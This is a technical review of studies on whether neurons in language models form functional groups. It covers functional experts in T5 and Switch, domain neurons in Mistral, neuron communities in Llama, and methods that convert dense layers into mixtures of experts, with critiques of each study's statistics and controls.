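The random groups' degree of 0.22 in T5 can't be the typical enrichment of the groups that passed, because an expert can't pass the test with an enrichment below 1. The degree is defined as zero for a layer with no functional experts, and the averages evidently include many such layers. If 0.7 percent of random groups in T5 pass, only about one layer in nine has any that do. Correcting for this gives the passing groups an enrichment of about 2, which is the fair comparison for MoEfication's 3.28.

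In an average functional expert for tasks in T5, about 6 of the 192 neurons are in the top 1 percent for a given task, compared with 2 in an average expert. In Switch, the figures are about 49 and 31 out of 3,072. Multiplying the proportion by the degree gives a rough estimate that functional experts contain 39 percent of the specialised neurons for a task in T5 and 35 percent in Switch, which would leave most of them in other experts. Zhou and colleagues later found stronger concentration in current models, though they measured domains, not functions.

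Neurons in the functional experts also tend to be more predictive overall, not only in the top 1 percent. Zhang and colleagues calculated the mean predictivity of all the neurons in each expert and tested how well it identifies the functional experts. The average precision was between 0.73 and 0.96, while guessing would give about 0.12 to 0.35.

### Why random groups pass the semantic test

Over a fifth of random groups count as functional experts for the semantic function, although the test should pass only one in a thousand. Since the groups are random, the formula must give the wrong variance for their totals.

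The formula treats the sub-functions as independent, but the same neurons are often good at several of them, so a group that happens to contain one of these neurons gets credit for it repeatedly. Some sub-functions also share data, because a word with three senses gives three pairs of senses, and the sentences for each sense appear in two of those pairs.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that the same 31 neurons in a T5 layer were the best for all 529 semantic sub-functions. A group would have 1.9 of them on average. A group with three would have a total of 3 × 529 = 1,587, far above the roughly 1,120 needed to count as a functional expert. About 31 percent of random groups would have three or more of these neurons and so would qualify by luck alone. In T5, 25.2 percent of groups actually qualify.

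The function with the most sub-functions is affected most, because adding up more counts makes the test sensitive to smaller deviations. The table below shows roughly how much enrichment an expert needs to pass, calculated from the binomial formula and the expert sizes.

| Function | Sub-functions | Enrichment needed in split T5 | Enrichment needed in Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 529 | 1.10 | 1.02 |
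| Knowledge | 39 | 1.4 | 1.09 |
| Task | 8 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| A single sub-function | 1 | 4.1 | 1.6 |

A Switch expert needs only about 2 percent more semantic neurons than average to count as "functional", so being significantly above chance means very little. The same pattern appears in the random groups, where the share that passes falls from over 20 percent for the semantic function to around 5 percent for knowledge and less than 1 percent for tasks.

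Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the sub-functions are not independent, so they compare the real experts with the random groups. For the semantic function, the real experts are ahead by 12.8 percentage points in Switch and 8.6 in T5. Zhang and colleagues average the random results over 1,000 partitions but do not report how much the results varied, so it is hard to tell from these numbers how unusual the real experts are.

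The study's appendix has a better test, which takes each sub-function separately and so doesn't depend on how the sub-functions are related. Random groups now pass 0.1 percent of the time in both models, as they should. Switch's experts pass 13.8 percent of the time for semantic sub-functions, 10.1 percent for knowledge and 12.4 percent for tasks. Split T5's experts pass 3.0, 3.8 and 3.9 percent of the time, respectively. This is the study's strongest evidence that specialised neurons are concentrated in certain experts in both models, and it holds for all three functions.

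In a Switch model that Zhang and colleagues trained themselves, sub-functions about similar words tended to share their best experts in the lowest expert layer, with an average rank correlation of about 0.6. In the higher layers, the correlation was close to zero. The lowest experts may therefore specialize by word similarity, while the higher ones specialize in a way that a measure of word similarity does not capture.

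### Does it matter when the experts were formed?

Switch has a larger proportion of functional experts, while split T5 has fewer but denser ones. Several differences between the two models could produce this pattern, so it is not enough to conclude that training with experts from the start spreads each function more widely, or that neurons are better organised in a dense model.

The most important difference between the models is the size of their experts. A Switch expert passes the test for tasks with an enrichment of 1.2, while a T5 expert needs 1.9. If both models had the same mixture of slightly and strongly enriched experts, more of Switch's would pass, and the average enrichment of those that passed would be lower. Related neurons can also make up a larger share of a small expert. A cluster of 100 could be about half of an expert with 192 neurons, but only about 3 percent of one with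 3,072.

The gap in proportions is clear only for tasks. For the semantic function, Switch and T5 have almost the same share of functional experts (34 of 96 and 65 of 192).

The two groupings also differ in how they relate to the test, because MoEfication favours groups with shared functions almost by construction. Two neurons with nearly identical input weights have nearly identical predictivity on all 576 tests, so if one is in the top 1 percent, the other usually is too.

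The T5 result is still informative, because the grouping used no information about the 576 tests and so did not have to match the three functions. It shows that many T5 neurons with a similar function also have similar weights or activity. In Switch, by contrast, the concentration developed during training, in groups fixed before training.

The study lacks two useful controls. The first is applying MoEfication to an untrained T5, which would show how much concentration the grouping method produces without any learned functions. Zhang and colleagues tested untrained models only with random groups. The second is regrouping the neurons of a Switch layer with MoEfication, which would show whether Switch's lower degree comes from its neurons or from how they are divided. If the regrouped experts were much denser than the originals, Switch would have related neurons that are split across its original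 experts.

Differences in training might also favour T5, especially for the task sub-functions, which all come from GLUE. According to T5X's *Models*, a list of the T5 versions Google has released, the original was trained on a mixture of web text and labelled tasks, including GLUE. A later version was trained on web text alone, but it uses gated neurons and MoEfication needs ReLU, so Zhang and colleagues almost certainly used the original. They also presented the tasks in the input format that T5's developers had designed for them. They note that Switch had not been trained on these tasks.

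The models also differed in how much training they received. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced T5, reports a million training steps on about a trillion tokens. The released Switch model with 16 experts was trained for 550,000 steps, and each expert processed about one token in sixteen. To study training checkpoints, Zhang and colleagues trained both models from scratch on the same web text, which removes these differences but not the difference in expert size.

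The choice of layers probably matters less. The study covers all twelve encoder layers of T5 but only the six in Switch that have experts. Neurons in higher layers are better at tasks, but Switch's expert layers are only slightly higher on average. Leaving out Switch's six ordinary layers is a larger problem, because they run on every token and might do some of the general work that T5 does in its most active experts.

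None of this affects the comparison with random groups, because those have the same sizes and use the same neurons as the real experts. The experiment therefore supports concentration in each model separately, but it provides little evidence about whether pre-partitioned or post-partitioned experts match functions better. Qiu and colleagues later built on the result for dense models, treating emergent modularity as an established property that fine-tuning can exploit.

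### Scoring neurons in experts that do not run

Predictivity requires an activation from every neuron on every sentence, which is a problem for Switch but not for T5. Switch runs only one expert per token, so most of its neurons have no activation on most tokens.

In their appendix, Zhang and colleagues define a neuron's activation from its input weights and the token. They leave out the routing weight, which they treat as scaling the neuron's output vector. By this definition, a neuron has an activation even if the router didn't choose its expert. They don't explain how they obtained these activations, and there are two obvious ways to do it.

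If every expert ran on every token, the scores measure what the neurons could detect, including on tokens the router would never send them. A neuron might be among the best at telling two senses of a word apart but be of no use to the model because the router always sends that word to other experts.

Counting neurons in unselected experts as inactive would let the router affect the scores. For example, if the router sent the word "loan" to one expert and "river" to another, many neurons in the first expert would be active only on sentences about finance. They would score well at separating the senses of "bank" even if they responded to every token they received. Because these neurons would all be in the same expert, the test would find concentration that reflects routing more than the neurons' functions.

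The published definition fits the first approach better. If the paper used that approach, the concentration in Switch is not just a side effect of routing, but it may include abilities that the model rarely uses. Splitting T5 does not raise this question, because all its neurons run on every token.

### Adding noise to T5's experts

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the model depends on its functional experts by disturbing them. In T5, they used the last four encoder layers, where predictivity for tasks is highest, and divided each layer into 96 experts of 32 neurons each, instead of 16 larger experts. They ranked the experts by total predictivity for four datasets and added random noise to every activation in the top ones. The noise had a variance of 4, chosen to match the size of normal activations. They repeated the experiment five times.

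Disturbing 10 percent of the experts in these layers, or about 3 percent of those in the encoder, cut average accuracy by nearly 30 points, to the level of guessing. Accuracy also fell on five datasets that were not used in the ranking.

For comparison, Zhang and colleagues added the same noise to an equal number of individual neurons, chosen at random, by predictivity for a single dataset, or by total predictivity for all four. Adding noise to whole experts did more damage than any of these, but only when the noise covered more than about 6 percent of the neurons. The researchers concluded that the neurons in an expert cooperate, so a single neuron cannot perform a function well without the others.

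That explanation is plausible, but there is another. If the neurons in an expert have similar output vectors, noise in all of them pushes the output along the same few directions, which could do more harm than noise spread over many directions, whether or not the neurons cooperate. The comparison also has no controls that disturb whole experts with low predictivity or whole random groups of 32 neurons. Without them, it is unclear how much of the damage comes from choosing experts with high predictivity.

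Adding noise is also a harsh intervention in a model as sparse as T5. In the T5-Base that Li and colleagues trained, about 2.7 percent of neurons, or 83 per layer, were active on a given token. Disturbing 10 percent of a layer gives about 307 neurons random activations on every token, and most of those neurons would otherwise have been inactive. The experiment therefore tests the effect of giving neurons wrong activations, which may be quite different from the effect of removing them.

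The noise might also have damaged the model in general. Accuracy on unseen datasets shows that the selected experts matter beyond the four datasets used to select them, but all nine datasets test language understanding. Zhang and colleagues did not check whether the same noise harmed the model's grasp of word meaning or factual knowledge less than its performance on tasks.

### Restricting the router in Switch

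Switch runs only one expert per token, so Zhang and colleagues restricted which experts its router could select. In one condition, the router could choose only from the functional experts for the task, and in the other, only from an equal number of randomly picked non-functional experts. They again applied the change to the last four layers. If this means the last four layers of the encoder, only two of them have experts.

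They then fine-tuned each model on 128 examples of the task, training the routers and the output weights in those layers. Over eight runs, they averaged the best accuracy that each run reached on the validation data:

| Task | Original | Without functional experts | Only functional experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 72.11 | 72.96 | 73.14 |
| MNLI | 53.94 | 50.94 | 56.24 |
| MRPC | 75.83 | 75.18 | 77.24 |
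| RTE | 65.66 | 65.30 | 65.43 |
| QNLI | 75.16 | 76.19 | 78.34 |
| QQP | 77.14 | 76.80 | 78.26 |
| SST-2 | 92.79 | 92.10 | 92.53 |
| Average | 73.23 | 72.78 | 74.45 |

Excluding the functional experts lowers the average score by only 0.45 points, and almost all of this comes from MNLI. On the other six tasks, the average loss is 0.03 points, and two scores go up. If the reported standard deviations are read as fractions, most are 1 to 4 points between runs, so a difference of 0.45 could easily be noise.

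The comparison between functional and non-functional experts is more convincing. Both conditions give the router the same number of choices, and the functional experts do better on all seven tasks, by 1.67 points on average. MNLI again accounts for nearly half of the total advantage, but the average over the other six tasks is still 1.07 points. The functional experts therefore seem slightly more useful for the tasks, although the model performs almost as well without them.

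Zhang and colleagues warn that T5's collapse and Switch's small drop in performance are not comparable, because they disturbed activations in T5 and the selection of experts in Switch. Noise corrupts T5's output, whereas Switch still gets a clean output from another expert. Fine-tuning could also have taught Switch's remaining experts to do the work of the missing ones. The Switch result therefore shows that other experts can replace the functional experts after some training, but not how much the model relied on the functional experts before.

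## Mistral 7B and other dense models: do neuron groups match functions?

The T5 result comes from a small model with ReLU neurons. Most later dense models are larger and use gated neurons, so their neuron groups might not match functions in the same way. Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024), in *Modularity in Transformers*, looked for this match in Mistral 7B and in a vision transformer, a model of similar design that classifies images. They also analyzed versions of both models with random weights, one of the controls missing from the T5 study.

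### Domain neurons and weight clusters in Mistral 7B

Pochinkov and colleagues worked with domains. For Mistral these were mostly parts of the Pile, a large public text collection, such as medical articles, court opinions and chat logs. For the vision transformer they were 20 broad classes of image, such as fish or insects. They scored each neuron by

score = mean |activation| on the domain / mean |activation| on general data

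Their published formula puts the domain dataset in the denominator, but their results only make sense with it in the numerator. The ratio prevents neurons that are strongly active on all inputs from ranking highly for every domain.

For each domain in Mistral, they removed the highest-scoring neurons until the model's next-token accuracy on that domain fell by 20 percent. This required removing 3.4 percent of the neurons on average. In the vision transformer, where they aimed for a larger drop, they had to remove 12.5 percent.

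The damage was often selective. Removing the neurons for PubMed Central, an archive of medical articles, cut Mistral's score on professional medicine questions to 65 percent of its original level but left professional law at 98 percent. Other removals clearly did not have the expected effect. Removing the neurons for court opinions did not lower the law score. Removing those for philosophy papers cut accuracy on European Parliament proceedings to 44 percent of its original level, while removing the Parliament's own neurons cut it only to 78 percent. Both collections may contain a lot of non-English text, in which case the "philosophy" neurons could partly be language neurons.

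Pochinkov and colleagues tested whether a domain's neurons fall in the same clusters by splitting each layer's neurons with balanced k-means on their input weights, as in MoEfication. Each layer had 128 clusters of 112 neurons in Mistral and 96 clusters of 32 in the vision transformer. They counted the domain's neurons in each cluster, sorted the clusters from highest count to lowest, and plotted the running total. The normalised area under this curve is 0.5 if the neurons are spread evenly and 1 if they are all in one cluster.

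Chance alone, however, would give an area above 0.5. If 3.4 percent of a Mistral layer's neurons were spread across the clusters at random, each cluster would get 3.8 on average, but a few would get eight or more and a few would get none. Sorting puts the clusters with the most of these neurons first, which raises the area to about 0.64. Comparing the result with the random model is therefore more informative than comparing it with 0.5.

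In both models, domain neurons matched the clusters better after training than with random weights. The match in the vision transformer was strongest in the early layers. In Mistral it was stronger in the early and late layers than in the middle.

This is good evidence that the T5 finding extends beyond T5, although it has gaps. Pochinkov and colleagues used only one random version of each model and acknowledge that the analysis needs more rigorous statistics. The random model is also an easy baseline to beat. Thousands of random weight vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost all at right angles to each other, so k-means divides them almost at random. The comparison shows that neurons with similar input weights tend to prefer the same domains in a trained model. Pochinkov and colleagues removed only individually selected neurons, never whole clusters, so they did not test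 whether the model relies on the clusters.

They suggest that layers close to the text or image divide more cleanly by domain. Differences in vocabulary could explain this. Early layers still carry much information about the current token, and late layers carry much about the next one. If domains use different words, neurons that respond to similar tokens will prefer the same domains. The stronger match in Mistral's early and late layers may therefore reflect vocabulary more than any deeper function.

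### Overlap before training

Pochinkov and colleagues also measured how many neurons each pair of domains shares. This pattern of overlap was already partly present in the random models, where some pairs shared many more neurons than others. Training reduced most of the extreme overlaps, especially between dissimilar domains. Closely related domains, such as PubMed Central and PubMed abstracts, kept their overlap or gained more.

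A model with random weights has no functions, so the early pattern must come from the data. A random neuron responds more strongly to inputs that point in the direction of its weights. Two collections with similar words produce similar inputs, so they strongly activate many of the same random neurons. Shared neurons are therefore weak evidence of a shared function without subtracting the overlap found in an untrained model.

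Pochinkov and colleagues interpret the similarity differently, as support for a weak version of the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a network's random starting weights already contain a smaller network that training can bring out. But their random Mistral was initialized separately from the real one, so a neuron in one has no particular relation to the neuron in the same position in the other. A shared pattern of overlap between domains therefore doesn't show whether particular neurons kept the roles they had before training.

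### Specialised neurons in Llama 3 and Mistral

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (*Configurable Foundation Models*, 2024) came closer to functions by using requests to a chat model. They took 1,000 requests for each of seven abilities (coding, mathematics, linguistics, knowledge, translation, ethics and writing) and kept only those labelled with just one of the seven. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, they averaged each neuron's absolute activation over each request. They used average precision to measure how well this average separated one ability from the other six, much like predictivity in the T5 study. An uninformative neuron scores about 0.14, because one request in seven is a positive example.

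The best neurons for coding, mathematics and translation scored above 0.8 in most layers. Neurons for the other four abilities were less specialised, and the average neuron was close to useless for every ability. Xiao and colleagues point out that the three high-scoring abilities involve text that looks very different from ordinary English. A neuron that detects brackets or Chinese characters would score well on this test even if it played no part in coding or translation.

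They then set the top 5 percent of neurons for each ability to zero and measured the increase in perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, on all seven abilities. Perplexity usually rose most for the ability whose neurons were removed. However, removing the "knowledge" neurons in Llama or the "translation" neurons in Mistral also significantly harmed the other abilities. Xiao and colleagues suspect that these sets included neurons that are active on nearly every input. Unlike the ratio used by Pochinkov and colleagues, average precision does not directly correct for such neurons.

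The top 5 percent of neurons for each ability largely differed from those for other abilities. Translation and linguistics shared more neurons than the 5 percent expected by chance, which makes sense because both depend on grammar. Xiao and colleagues left clustering the neurons to future work, so their results support specialisation in dense models but do not show whether neurons with a shared function form groups.

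### Four kinds of task in larger models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) provides the most extensive evidence on larger dense models. It covers six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, studied on 46 tasks. The tasks fall into four areas that correspond to separate networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning.

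Their method judges a neuron by its effect on the answer. Each problem comes in two nearly identical versions with different correct answers. For example, "The keys on the table" continues with "are" and "The key on the table" with "is". A neuron's score is

score = (activation on original − activation on alternative) × gradient

The gradient measures how much a small change in the neuron's activation would change the model's preference for the correct answer. A neuron scores highly only if its activation differs between the versions and the answer depends on that activation.

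For each task, Han and colleagues took the top 0.1 percent of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. For each pair of tasks, they divided the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one. This overlap averaged 12.9 percent for tasks in the same area and 3.0 percent for tasks in different areas. This means that two tasks in the same area share roughly 23 percent of their top neurons, and two from different areas share about 6 percent. Random sets would share 0.1 percent, so even tasks in different areas share far more neurons than expected by chance.

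To test whether the models rely on these neurons, Han and colleagues disturbed the top neurons for one task while the model did another. They replaced the neurons' activations with those from the alternative version of the problem. These values are realistic, unlike the random noise in the T5 experiment.

| Area of the disturbed neurons | Accuracy drop on other tasks in the area | Accuracy drop on tasks in other areas |
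|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The average drop was 25.9 percent within an area and 2.5 percent across areas. The within-area average is somewhat inflated because many of the 20 formal reasoning tasks, out of 46 tasks in total, are variants of the same arithmetic. The 20 formal reasoning tasks account for 190 of the 290 pairs of tasks within an area. Giving the four areas equal weight lowers the average to 19.1 percent, still far above the drop across areas.

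Tasks in the same area also tend to share words and formats. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same prompt template. Han and colleagues tested whether this explains the result by using GPT-2, an old model that cannot solve the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from the rest, but not the three kinds of reasoning from each other. If shared wording explained the whole result, GPT-2's neurons should have separated all four areas.

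The important neurons for all four areas were concentrated in the same middle-to-late layers, though language also had many in the early layers. The areas mostly had different important neurons, which is encouraging because a partition within a layer could separate them. Han and colleagues did not test whether the neurons for one area have similar weights or are active together, so it is unclear whether a method like MoEfication would group them together.

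*Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025) studied Llama 2 and two related models, using whole blocks of weights as its units. It linked blocks to skills by pruning the model and measuring which datasets it then did worse on. Groups of blocks had distinct mixtures of skills, but the skills did not group into the usual cognitive categories, such as memory or social cognition. Fine-tuning the blocks associated with a skill also gave no clear advantage over fine-tuning the same number of random blocks. This may be partly because different functions use different neurons in the same layers. A whole block would then mix functions, making a clean division between blocks unlikely.

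### Neuron communities across layers

All these studies chose the domains or tasks in advance. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, started from the neurons instead. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million pieces of text and estimated how much each neuron affected the prediction at the end of each one:

importance = |activation × gradient of the top prediction's log probability|

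They kept the five most important neurons in each layer and linked neurons that were often important together. Unlike the edge weight in MoEfication, these links are corrected for how often each neuron is important on its own. They then used a standard community-detection algorithm to divide the graph at six levels of detail. Links can connect neurons in different layers, so a community can include neurons from more than one layer.

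Shilov and colleagues tested the communities on new text by setting neurons to zero and measuring how far the model's next-token probabilities shifted. They used KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. A community had to pass three tests within the same set of layers:

- Removing the community shifts the prediction by at least 0.7.
- Removing all neurons in those layers, except a few that are almost always important, also shifts it by at least 0.7.
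- Keeping only the community and those few always-important neurons shifts it by at most 0.2.

The second test matters because a layer that contributes nothing to a prediction would make any community in it look sufficient.

One community has six neurons, each in a different layer. After "an", they promote words that start with a vowel. On random texts ending in "an", removing the six caused a median shift of 4.99. Keeping them and four always-important neurons, while removing the other 86,006 neurons in those layers, caused a median shift of 0.053. The rest of the model was intact, so the six neurons are sufficient only for what their own layers contribute.

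The neurons in this community are partly interchangeable. When these were the only neurons left in their layers, removing any one of the six made almost no difference, but removing several did serious damage. Other communities are more fragile. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the average shift from 0.05 to 7.37.

In total, communities of at most 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3 percent of texts. For 8.7 percent of texts, a single community explained at least four layers, and for 3.3 percent at least twelve. As a control, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between communities within each layer. In a smaller run, the shuffled communities covered 2.9 percent of texts, compared with 9.9 percent for the real ones. Some shuffled communities probably pass because they contain a single neuron that is important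 enough by itself. Most of the coverage still depends on which neurons are grouped together.

When Shilov and colleagues selected neurons in the same run by the size of their activations, without the gradient, coverage fell to about 2.7 percent, slightly below that of the shuffled communities. This suggests that neurons that are strongly active together are often not the ones that produce a prediction together, which is a reason for caution about methods based on co-activation. It isn't a direct test of MoEfication, which groups all the neurons in a layer and not just the five most active.

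Few of the communities correspond to subjects. Shilov and colleagues had a language model classify 5,281 of them, and it labeled 42.3 percent as completing common phrases such as "each other". It labeled another 19.5 percent as mostly suppressing particular words that the studied model would otherwise predict too often. Only 9.0 percent were labeled as promoting the vocabulary of a topic, such as football or abstract algebra, and these covered 3.0 percent of the explained texts. The labels may be inaccurate or too broad, but they suggest that "medicine" or "law" is often the wrong level at which to look for small groups.

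The method leaves predictions for about 90 percent of texts unexplained. Some of these predictions may depend on many neurons, while others may depend on small groups that the method missed. The method examines only the last token, so it cannot find groups that work across several positions. At each level of detail, it also assigns each neuron to only one community, even if the neuron contributes to several.

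### Modules covering the whole model

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, also searched across layers, but divided all the neurons into a few large modules. They recorded every neuron's average activation on a set of chat requests in three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, after rescaling so that all neurons were comparable. Their algorithm then sorted the neurons and the requests into matching groups at the same time. It looks for the division that maximises

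average activation within modules × balance of module sizes

The algorithm starts from ordinary clusters and moves one neuron at a time to whichever module gives the highest value. It then does the same with the requests, and repeats both steps until nothing moves. Without the balance term, it might produce one huge module and several tiny ones.

Yu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise the type of request from each module's average activity. With 15 modules in the 7-billion-parameter model, it was right 82.4 percent of the time, compared with 79.1 percent for the best ordinary clustering method. Dividing the model into more modules split broad ones into narrower ones, such as general writing into creative, formal and professional writing. A module for information retrieval was mostly in the lower layers, and one for mathematics and code mostly in the deeper ones.

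The advantage over ordinary clustering is small, and the comparison does not include random modules, so it is hard to tell how much of the accuracy depends on the grouping. Requests for code and poems differ so much that even crude averages of activity might separate them. Yu and colleagues also do not report removing any modules, so their results show which neurons are active together on similar requests, but not whether the model depends on the modules.

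The two methods find groups of very different sizes. Ten equal modules in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 would have about 53,000 neurons each, while many of Shilov and colleagues' communities have fewer than ten neurons. If every neuron must belong to exactly one module and the modules must be similar in size, it is almost impossible to find a small group that does one precise job.

In an earlier search across layers, *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used a technique from brain imaging to find recurring patterns of activity. Masking some of these patterns, typically less than 2 percent of the units, seriously impaired the models. But each unit is an entry in a layer's output vector, and all the neurons in the layer contribute to it, so the result provides little evidence about how neurons are grouped.

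### What a partition within one layer misses

MoEfication groups neurons separately in each layer, and the tests for functional experts also count specialised neurons within each layer. This works for a function with many neurons in one layer, but it cannot detect the community of six neurons that handles "an", because each is in a different layer. A single neuron always sits in exactly one expert, so counts within a layer cannot show whether the six belong together.

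Many of the groups that Shilov and colleagues found span several layers. Of the texts their communities explain, about 84 percent have a single community that accounts for at least four layers. Partitioning each layer separately would split these communities into pieces, often of only a few neurons each. A cluster of 112 neurons in Mistral could hold dozens of these pieces, so even if it kept each piece whole, it would probably serve many unrelated functions.

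Removing one expert can also mislead if neurons in other layers can take over, as they do for "an". An experiment would have to remove the right experts in several layers at once to show that the model depends on the group.

Some functions involve few enough neurons for a partition within a layer to capture them. Shilov and colleagues found a multiplication community with 42 neurons in four layers, or about ten per layer. If all ten in a layer were in one cluster of 112 neurons, they would stand out, since fewer than one would be expected there by chance. Shilov and colleagues did not compare their communities with weight clusters, so it is not known whether these neurons share a cluster.

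## Recent conversions: splitting gated layers and copying them

Since MoEfication, researchers have also converted dense models with gated layers into working mixtures of experts. Some methods split each layer's neurons among the experts, as MoEfication did, while others copy the whole layer into every expert (upcycling). Splitting can reveal groups that the dense model already has, unlike copying, which can only show whether groups develop later.

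### A clustering signal for gated layers

MoEfication grouped neurons by their input weights or by how often they were active together. Both signals become ambiguous in gated layers, where each neuron has two rows of input weights, g for the gate and u for the other input. Two neurons can have the same g but opposite u. The same tokens then open both gates, so the neurons are active together, but one activation is positive whenever the other is negative. Clustering by g puts them in the same expert, while clustering by u separates them. If MoEfication's edge weight included negative activations, it would also separate them, because the product of the two activations is never positive.

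Recent methods avoid this problem by recording how neurons behave on sample text. They use either the activation's absolute value or the gate alone.

### Always-active and sometimes-active neurons

Pei, Zhen and colleagues took the first approach in *Analytical FFN-to-MoE Restructuring via Activation Pattern Analysis* (2025). They ran Llama-2 7B on 16,384 tokens of Wikipedia text and, for each token, marked the ten neurons in each layer with the largest activations. A neuron's activation rate is the share of tokens for which it is marked.

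When they marked the top 1,000 neurons instead, most neurons were marked on a small share of tokens, typically around 7 percent, but some were marked on nearly every token. If a conversion spreads these frequently marked neurons over all the experts, the router can't skip any expert without losing some of them. Pei and colleagues therefore put the neurons marked most often into a shared expert that always runs. They clustered the remaining neurons by the tokens on which they were marked.

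In their main set-up, the shared expert has three eighths of the neurons, and the rest form five equal experts, of which the router picks three. To build the router without training, they find the neuron closest to the centre of each cluster and use its activation as the expert's score. This is a more careful version of MoEfication's weakest baseline, which represented each expert by a random neuron. Oddly, the router's score keeps the sign of an activation although the profile ignores it, so an expert whose representative neuron has a large negative activation ranks last even if the whole expert is strongly active.

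Pei and colleagues compared their method with older groupings on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing scores 25 percent. Every converted model ran 75 percent of its feed-forward neurons and received the same small amount of fine-tuning.

| Grouping | Original router | Pei and colleagues' router |
|---|---|---|
| Weight clusters (MoEfication) | 35.17 | 37.33 |
| Weight clusters, with averages for skipped experts | 36.37 | 39.21 |
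| Experts built for particular domains | 31.24 | 36.79 |
| Activation clusters and a shared expert | – | 44.02 |

With the same router, the new grouping gains 4.8 to 7.2 points over the others. But this last step both adds the shared expert and replaces the clusters. The shared expert could account for most of the gain, since it guarantees that the busiest neurons always run. Pei and colleagues did not test a shared expert with weight clusters or random groups, which would have helped separate the two effects. They also say that weight clusters beat co-activation groups in the original MoEfication experiments, although the two were about equal there with a trained router.

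Another reason to doubt the clusters is that the method may group many neurons because they are rarely marked, not because they are active together. With ten marks per token and 11,008 neurons per layer, a neuron receives about 15 marks on average over the whole sample, and those outside the shared expert receive fewer. The distance between two neurons is the number of tokens on which only one of them is marked. Two unrelated neurons with two marks each, on different tokens, are therefore closer (distance 4) than two clearly related neurons with 40 marks each, 30 of them on the same tokens (distance 20). MoEfication's edge weight had the opposite bias, towards frequently active neurons.

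The shared expert seems to reflect something stable in the model. When Pei and colleagues profiled mathematics, science and code separately, the shared experts for any two of these had 80 to 86 percent of their neurons in common. Two random sets, each containing three eighths of the neurons, would share 37.5 percent. The division into shared and routed neurons only separates them by how often they are active, though Pei and colleagues see it as evidence of functional specialisation. They did not test what the routed experts respond to.

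Perplexity rises sharply as more neurons are skipped, which suggests that the groups are far from cleanly separated. In a version with 16 experts, skipping a quarter of the neurons raised Llama-2 7B's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.27 to 5.78, skipping half raised it to 7.71, and skipping three quarters raised it to 12.73. The model had been fine-tuned on the same kind of text, which should make these increases look smaller.

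Pei and colleagues also applied the method to Qwen3-30B-A3B, which already has experts, by splitting each expert into a shared part and several routed parts. The average score on three tests fell from 75.61 to 68.59. The model kept most of its performance, so even within one expert, not every neuron is needed for every token routed to that expert. But the loss was slightly larger than for Llama-2 7B (66.51 to 60.59), so the results don't suggest that the smaller experts divide more cleanly.

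### Profiling neurons by task

*ExpertWeaver* uses only the gate to profile each neuron. Its sample has five examples from each of 48 tasks, including translation, summarisation and judging sentiment. A neuron's profile lists its average gate activation on each example. Neurons with similar profiles respond to similar tasks, though not necessarily to the same tokens.

To decide how large the shared expert should be, the method measures how much each neuron's activity varies between tasks:

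CV = standard deviation across tasks / mean across tasks

A neuron that is equally active on four tasks has a CV of 0, while one with an average activation of 1 on one task and 0 on the other three has a CV of 1.73. Neurons above 0.6 count as specialised, and the shared expert's portion of the layer is

shared portion = 0.7 − 0.5 × share of specialised neurons

If half of a layer's neurons are specialised, the shared portion is 0.45, or 29 of 64 experts. Running 75 percent of the layer takes 48 experts, so the router adds 19 of the remaining 35. The CV determines only the size of the shared expert. Its members are the neurons with the highest average activation, so a very active neuron can be included even if it is much more active on some tasks than on others. Balanced k-means groups the other neurons by their profiles, and the router scores each group by the average gate weights of its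 members.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the first and last layers had mostly low CVs, while many neurons in the middle layers were specialised. Pochinkov and colleagues found that domain neurons matched weight clusters less well in the middle of Mistral. These findings are compatible, because neurons in the middle layers could be selective without having similar input weights, and weight clusters would then miss them.

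Without fine-tuning, the converted Llama-3-8B scored an average of 60.4 on five tests, compared with 57.2 for an earlier version of Pei and colleagues' method. The two methods also differ in their sample texts, their gating signal and how they size the shared expert, so better groups may not be the only reason for the 3.2-point difference.

Two experiments in *ExpertWeaver* that used the same five tests allow a more revealing comparison. In one, the model kept the half of its neurons with the largest gate activations on each token, without grouping them. In the other, it ran three quarters of its neurons as experts.

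| Model | All neurons | Best 50% of neurons, chosen individually | 75% of neurons, chosen as experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 72.8 | 68.2 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.2 | 72.9 | 67.0 |

Choosing neurons individually loses much less, even though it drops twice as many. If the neurons needed on a token were mostly in the same experts, choosing experts should have come much closer. Some of the loss must also come from the router, which only estimates each expert's activity, whereas the individual method uses the exact value of every gate. Zhang and colleagues separated these two causes in T5 by choosing experts by their true activations, but there is no such test here.

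### Do the split experts specialise by task?

*ExpertWeaver* presents a map of tasks as evidence that neurons form clusters by task. Related tasks have similar patterns of activity in this map, but it doesn't compare the neurons with each other. Two translation tasks can activate many of the same neurons because their texts look alike, and Pochinkov and colleagues found that similar domains share neurons even in a model with random weights. The comparison doesn't include an untrained model, so it can't show how much of the similarity comes from the texts.

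The choice of sample texts also mattered only a little. Replacing the 48 tasks with ordinary web text lowered the average for Qwen2.5-7B from 67.0 to 65.8. Using only a quarter of the tasks lowered it more, to 63.9. Web text is varied too, so this doesn't rule out task groups, but it suggests that the method depends more on variety than on the specific tasks.

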